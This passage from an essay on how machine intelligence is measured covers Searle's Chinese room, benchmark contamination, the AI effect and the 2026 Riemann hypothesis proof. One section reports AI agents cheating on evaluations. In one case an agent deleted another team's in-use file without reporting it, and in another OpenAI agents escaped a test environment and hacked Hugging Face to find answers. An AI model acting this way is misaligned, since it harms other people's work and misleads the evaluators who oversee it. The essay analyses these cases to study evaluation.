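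Understanding is harder to set aside, since it seems to affect what a system can do. Descartes wrote in 1637, in a passage Chollet quotes, that machines might do some things as well as people or better but would fail at others, revealing that they did not act from understanding. Russell can accept this because it is a claim about competence. A pupil who can recite Pythagoras's theorem but can't work out how long a ladder she needs lacks something that a more varied test would reveal. An evaluator can test a machine for the same gap by asking it to apply a familiar idea to an unfamiliar problem or to find the faulty step in someone else's solution.

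The philosopher John Searle made a more difficult objection in 1980, because he granted the machine complete success. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to match and copy characters, producing answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, and Searle argued that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either. A common reply is that the man is only part of a system that does understand, just as no single neuron in a speaker's brain understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

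No test of behaviour can settle this, since Searle assumes that the behaviour is the same. Russell can say that the missing understanding makes no difference to what the machine will do or how dangerous it is. He has less to say about whether the machine's success matters to the machine. His fullest definition refers to what an entity "wants", and if wanting requires feeling, a machine without feelings achieves only objectives that people have given or ascribed to it. Its score would stay the same, because calculating V requires only a stated objective, but whether the machine wants anything would matter to anyone deciding how to treat it.

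### Answers seen in training

Even an evaluator who cares only about competence can misread a score if the system has already seen the test. Many benchmark questions and their answers are on the internet, where developers collect much of their training text. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of a benchmark's public questions right, but only 70 percent of new, equally difficult questions. If it always answers memorised questions correctly and gets 70 percent of the other public questions right, it has memorised two thirds of the public questions, since 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.9. Its 70 percent score is then a better estimate than its 90 percent score of how well it would do on questions it hasn't seen.

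Keeping the questions secret prevents memorisation but not all special preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could have a model invent puzzles like those in ARC, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a secret puzzle would probably resemble one the model had practised. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it.

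Its evidence includes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation did not mention ARC in its instructions or say which colour each number stood for, but the model used ARC's own colour code in its reasoning, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This strongly suggests that the model's training included ARC data, but it doesn't show how much the data raised the model's score. The foundation's remedy is to make the secret tasks different in kind from the public examples, so that practising on the examples is not also practice for the secret tasks.

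### Success by cheating

A system can also get a high score on a task it has never seen by violating the task's intent. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, averaged over 25 scenarios.

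Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Whether it succeeded depends on how we state the objective.

| What the agent does | Free the space | Free the space without harming other teams |
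|---|---|---|
| Deletes the file in use | 1 | 0 |
| Deletes enough unused files | 1 | 1 |
| Deletes nothing | 0 | 0 |

If *U* is the first objective, the agent that deleted the other team's file is as intelligent at this task as a careful one. If *U* is the second, which is presumably what the teams wanted, it does no better than an agent that does nothing. The agent might have an excuse if it couldn't have known that the file was in use, but if it could have checked and didn't, it is like the man who crosses a busy road without looking.

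A model with a high cheating rate can still be capable. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.2 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and cheating can itself take skill. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) that in July a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The break-in was good evidence that the agents could hack, although any answers they found would have been no evidence that they could do the evaluation's exercises.

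The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and warns in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that a model may appear to have a capability when it has only exploited the test. Cheating can have a very large effect on the results, as METR's conflicting estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

Evaluators can read the record of what an agent did, or write the forbidden shortcuts into *U* before the test. If they discover a new shortcut, they can block it and rerun the test. If the score stays about the same, the agent could do the task and cheated anyway, but if it falls sharply, the first result showed only that the agent could find the shortcut.

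## Judging whether the bar has been raised

AI researchers have complained for decades about the *AI effect*, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb each successful piece of AI, and AI researchers keep only the problems they haven't solved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that people tend to dismiss a system as "just computation" once they understand it. The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Douglas Hofstadter reported it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler later said he had been talking about intelligence, not AI.

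Complaining that a success no longer counts as AI is different from complaining that it no longer counts as intelligence. Engineers once counted reading printed text as AI, and now it is a feature of any office scanner. This change of label does no harm, since researchers naturally concentrate on what they can't yet do. The label can also be added later. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, points out that people didn't call neural networks AI in the 1990s but now do for marketing reasons. The complaint about intelligence is more serious, because if people always withdraw the word after a success, no machine can ever be called intelligent for long.

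### Before and after

To show that someone has raised the bar for machine intelligence, we need that person's opinion from both before and after a machine met the old standard. The opinions of a group can mislead us. Suppose 100 people doubt that machines are intelligent. Forty would change their minds if a machine became world chess champion, thirty if one could pass for a person in conversation, and thirty if one proved a famous theorem. After a machine wins the chess championship, the first forty stop objecting, and the other sixty say chess was never the point. After a machine passes for a person in conversation, the last thirty say the same about conversation. Someone who listens only to the remaining doubters would think the bar had been raised twice, although nobody changed their standard.

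In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

So Hofstadter did change his mind about chess, but he had a good reason. He had expected a champion program to be able to do other things, and Deep Blue couldn't. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, recalls weaker reasons that people gave for discounting chess after Deep Blue won its match in 1997, such as that the game is finite and has well-defined rules. Both facts were already true in 1974, when, the post suggests, hardly anyone would have said that chess could be played well without intelligence.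 The post adds that people dismissed IBM's Watson as a parlour trick when it won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* But it doesn't name any of these people, so they may have held these views all along.

The clearest early statement of the bar for translation came from the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in 1960. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who finds his toy box. A translator has to realise that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that no program could work this out, since it would need a vast store of general knowledge. Language models now handle such sentences easily. His example has been in print for more than sixty years, so a model may have seen it in training, but new ones are easy to make up. Few people seem to have announced that translation no longer requires intelligence. It became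 a free feature on phones and people mostly stopped mentioning it in arguments about machine intelligence, which is probably how the AI effect usually works.

Alan Turing set a threshold for his own test in 1950. He predicted that in about fifty years, machines would play his imitation game so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. A machine that good would fool at least 30 percent of questioners. In a test at the University of California San Diego in March 2025, people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 percent of the time, as Johnson reports in an article for the university, so they chose the machine much more often than they chose the actual humans.

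Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the Turing test is a poor one because programs can pass it by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. Their example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy and reportedly passed in 2014. This objection is more than ten years older than GPT-4.5's result, and Block's and Searle's are older still, so these critics didn't move the bar in 2025. Anyone who relied on the test until 2025 and then decided that it measured nothing did move the bar, unless they had learned something new about the test.

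### The proofs of 2026

In July 2025, when AI had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Litt thought AI still lacked abilities such as long-term planning, though he said it might gain some of them soon.

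Sixteen months later, on 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Lean community has verified it. Just before the announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus was for a proof around 2035, down from the 2040s in July.

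This is a good case for studying the AI effect because people had chosen the task long before, so nobody could say afterwards that AI companies had picked an easy problem and called it hard. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, as saying that the Riemann hypothesis was the result people most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

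Some people took the result at face value. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks we will remember it as the moment when AI overtook people in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Aaronson's title mocked the phrase "stochastic parrots", a dismissive 2021 name for language models, but several readers missed the joke and scolded him for insulting the models. Shortly before the proof, Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, had called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", a claim that is now much harder to defend.

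Others found the proof less impressive. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something that mathematicians can understand and share, and should give them insight. Mathematicians made the same complaint in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, so this bar did not go up in November, though it may look that way because many mathematicians regard a fully formal proof as the gold standard. De Toffoli and Duede also have a different objective in mind. Alpöge and Claude succeeded completely if the objective is to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they have so far achieved much less in explaining to mathematicians why it is true. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument a great deal.

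In October, Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) repeated the argument from their earlier book that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They dismissed rising benchmark scores partly because models may have seen the questions in training. That explanation can't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because there was no proof to memorise. Their main argument is unaffected, because it is about acting in open-ended, constantly changing environments, and pure mathematics isn't such an environment. They haven't raised the bar, but one of their reasons for dismissing AI's successes is now weaker.

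### Articles about AI and articles about trees

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested for the AI effect in five studies, published in 2023, with 5,111 participants in total. In the first, they identified which human attributes people thought AI shared, such as logic, memory and language, and which people thought were distinctively human, such as humour, personality and having beliefs. In the second, some participants read an article about advances in AI and others read one about trees. All of them then rated how essential various attributes are to being human.

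People who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential. Two further studies examined other explanations, such as participants treating AI as a person or guessing what the researchers wanted to hear. In the last study, mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

Participants put more weight on what machines lacked, but they did not rate the shared attributes as any less essential, the two psychologists explain in an article for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. From Tesler's remark, we would expect lower ratings for logic and language, because machines had acquired those abilities. The article gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and with about a thousand people per study, even a small difference could show up.

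The studies also asked what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. Someone can decide that humour matters more to being human without thinking any less of a computer's ability to do arithmetic. The participants read their articles before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and Santoro and Monin wonder whether people who use these tools every day would react the same way.

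### The dispute in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist answered yes (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They set the bar with an informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. It doesn't need perfection or mastery of every subject, since no individual person has either.

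Johnson describes the three levels of evidence used by Chen and colleagues. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues thought that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that this was more than enough. They complain that the AI industry asks for perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody demands of a person before calling her intelligent. We judge other people by their conversation and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines the same way.

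Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the textbook, had argued for this idea earlier with Blaise Agüera y Arcas in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could already run programs of every kind.

In the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that it matters where a performance comes from. A quick look is enough to recognise fruit in a grocery store, but not if we know that people have spent years making convincing imitations. When a person writes a good essay, we assume she did something like what we do when we write. We know that a language model came about in a completely different way, so the same essay is weaker evidence. Maudlin is right that background knowledge should affect how we interpret evidence. This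 would normally mean that we need more evidence from a machine, but when another reader asked whether any performance could be good enough by itself, he answered, "No, of course not." Like Block, he gave the table of stored answers as his reason.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, adds that engineers know language models work by predicting the next piece of text. He argues that this explains what the models do, so we don't need to suppose that they understand anything. To establish that a machine is intelligent, on his view, we would need behaviour that its known mechanism can't fully explain.

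Probably no machine could meet this condition, since everything a machine does results from its mechanism. If neuroscientists explained the brain completely, the same rule would seem to count against people, unless we exempt them because they are the original examples of intelligence. This was Brooks's complaint. It is also doubtful that much has been explained. Knowing that Claude predicts text doesn't tell us how it found a proof, just as knowing that neurons fire doesn't tell us how Alpöge found one.

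The philosopher Edward Feser goes further in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), where he compares AI to stage magicians, who can make their tricks more convincing without ever doing real magic. In his view, better performance only makes a better simulation. One of his readers asked whether there is anything he thinks computers will never be able to do. If there isn't, Feser's bar never moves, but it isn't a bar for performance, so no test could show whether a system meets it.

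Quattrociocchi and colleagues reverse the accusation, saying that Chen and colleagues have lowered the bar. They argue that "artificial general intelligence" used to mean flexible competence in a wide range of environments, as in Legg and Hutter's definition, and that some people now use it for high scores on familiar tests. Unlike Maudlin and Feser, they rely partly on differences in what people and models do. People and models often reached the same verdicts when researchers asked them to judge the reliability of news sources. But when the evidence was limited or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently. An evaluator could include this difference in *U* by subtracting points for confident mistakes, and a better model could then avoid the penalty.

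A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* made a similar complaint, that Chen and colleagues set the bar low when it suits them. Chen and colleagues had said it was unfair to expect AI to match number theorists at number theory and physicists at physics, since no human has mastered both. The reader replied that no human has an AI system's memory or energy supply either. This is a reasonable demand for equal resources. But nine months later AI had helped to solve the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in number theory, so a reader who still found AI unimpressive in that field would need a new reason.

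### When a new test is a better test

People who revise a test of intelligence after a machine passes it need independent evidence that the machine lacks what the test was supposed to detect. Otherwise, the machine's success is just as good a reason to trust the test and change their minds about the machine. They often see themselves as being like a doctor who looks for a better pregnancy test after a man tests positive. Nobody would accuse the doctor of raising the bar for pregnancy, because she can tell that the man isn't pregnant without relying on the test.

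The independent evidence about Deep Blue was that it could only play chess. Melanie Mitchell describes such evidence about language models in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. In one test problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the small kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple found that models that had done well on a standard set of school problems did much worse when irrelevant details like this were added. Mitchell also points out that tests made for people were designed for test-takers who haven't memorised much of the internet. These are good reasons to change a test. Developers can also learn from them what a better model would have to do, which they can't learn from the objection that "it's only a simulation".

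Some critics gave their reasons in advance. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more* ..., written when GPT-3 was the newest model, Pinker doubted that larger versions would avoid its blunders, and said that even if they did, this would not show that they were approaching general intelligence. So he didn't invent that objection later. He also said that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how well it could imitate them. People now use its successors for both, so this remark no longer supports his case.

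Some disagreements about the bar may have no solution. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who noticed that competent speakers argue endlessly about words such as "art" and "democracy". People use these words to praise things as well as to describe them, and they praise for different reasons. Gallie called such concepts *essentially contested*. If "intelligence" is partly like this, more evidence about what machines can do won't end the argument. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early version of GPT-4, they and their critics largely agreed about what the model had done. *Turing cycles* reaches a similar conclusion more simply. It argues that human-level intelligence is a mix of many abilities, so the answer to the question in *Nature* is yes in one sense and no in another.

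The reactions to the Riemann proof fit this prediction quite well. People disagree about what "intelligence" means, so one person can care most about proofs and another about looking after children. But that disagreement doesn't justify someone who cared about proofs in dropping them as a criterion once a machine produces one.

### Three questions to ask

To tell a better test from a raised bar, we can ask:

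1. Did the critic fix the task, the agent and the threshold before the result?
2. Could the critic have given the reason for the new test before the result?
3. Would most people pass the new test?

If the answer to the first question is no, there may have been no definite bar to move. In 2021 the magazine writer Toews listed four things that AI couldn't do, including using common sense and understanding cause and effect. The 2024 blog post checked the list against GPT-4. When asked what a man had eaten if he had ordered a steak and left a big tip, GPT-4 usually gave the right answer. It was fairly bad at cause and effect, but people are too, and nobody could say whether it had failed because Toews had set no pass mark.

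The second question separates objections to the test from objections to the result. The third matters only when the claim is about human-level intelligence. Failing a test that nearly everyone fails can show that a machine isn't the best in the world, but not that it is less intelligent than a typical person. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* reports that, before the Riemann proof, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said AI hadn't yet "solved math" because OpenAI's model wasn't building new branches of mathematics. This is a sensible standard for solving mathematics, but not for human-level intelligence, because most mathematicians have never built a new branch.

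Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's response to the Riemann proof is a good case to try. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it showed general intelligence, and compared it to Deep Blue's victory. He argued that Alpöge had guided the work for months, that it relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean, and that other fields have no comparable way of checking answers. He added that, as far as he knew, the proof contained no new techniques.

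On the first question, people had specified the task but not the agent, since they had talked for years about "an AI" proving the Riemann hypothesis without saying how much a mathematician could help. Marcus can therefore fairly point out that the agent was Alpöge together with Claude. How much each contributed is a factual question, and Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

Marcus does well on the second question because he gave his reasons before November. Six weeks before the proof, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI's new results might be a real step towards general intelligence, or only a clever use of Lean in a field where answers are easy to check. Earlier in the year, he, Quattrociocchi and Capraro had written that solutions to open problems did not change their assessment, because models depended on human help and mostly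 recombined existing techniques. Alpöge describes one of the ideas behind the proof as "new and shocking", so the claim about recombining techniques may turn out to be wrong.

The answer to the third question is mixed. Most people can deal with many kinds of everyday situations, so it is fair to ask the same of a machine meant to match them. But most people could not prove the Riemann hypothesis with any amount of help, let alone invent new techniques for it. Marcus also quotes a journalist's remark that the proof doesn't help anyone work out a corporate tax return, but most people couldn't do that either.

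Overall, Marcus has not raised the bar, though parts of his argument would exclude nearly everyone. He doesn't say in his post what a machine would have to do to convince him, but in December 2024 he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Several of the tasks, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, are far beyond most people, but neither side can change the list now.

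### What Russell's definition keeps fixed

Someone who accepts Russell's definition can't say that chess stopped requiring intelligence in 1997. Once we have stated the task, the agent and the objective, V is the same number whether a person or a machine achieves it, and it doesn't fall when we find out how the machine works. Deep Blue was highly intelligent at chess, and it still would be if every phone could play better. Hofstadter discovered that being intelligent at chess implies very little about other tasks, and Russell never claimed otherwise.

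The definition does not protect the choice of the next task in this way. The scores below are invented, and a typical person gets 1 on each task.

| Task | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Conversation | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Proofs | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Housework | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average of all four | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Average of tasks below 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

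A critic who drops each task once the machine has mastered it gets the last row. That average can never reach 1, because it leaves out every task on which the machine scores 1. An enthusiast who mentions only the tasks the machine has mastered makes the opposite mistake and gets an average of 1 on every test, including the first. Neither has misreported a score or changed the threshold on any task.

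Keeping the old tasks on the list prevents both mistakes, as long as nobody adds new tasks just because the machine is good or bad at them. Evaluators can avoid doing so by writing a long list before anyone has tested the machine, such as everything a hospital's staff did last month, and drawing tasks from it at random. The choice of source still affects which tasks are drawn, since a hospital's list will include a lot of lifting and washing but no number theory.
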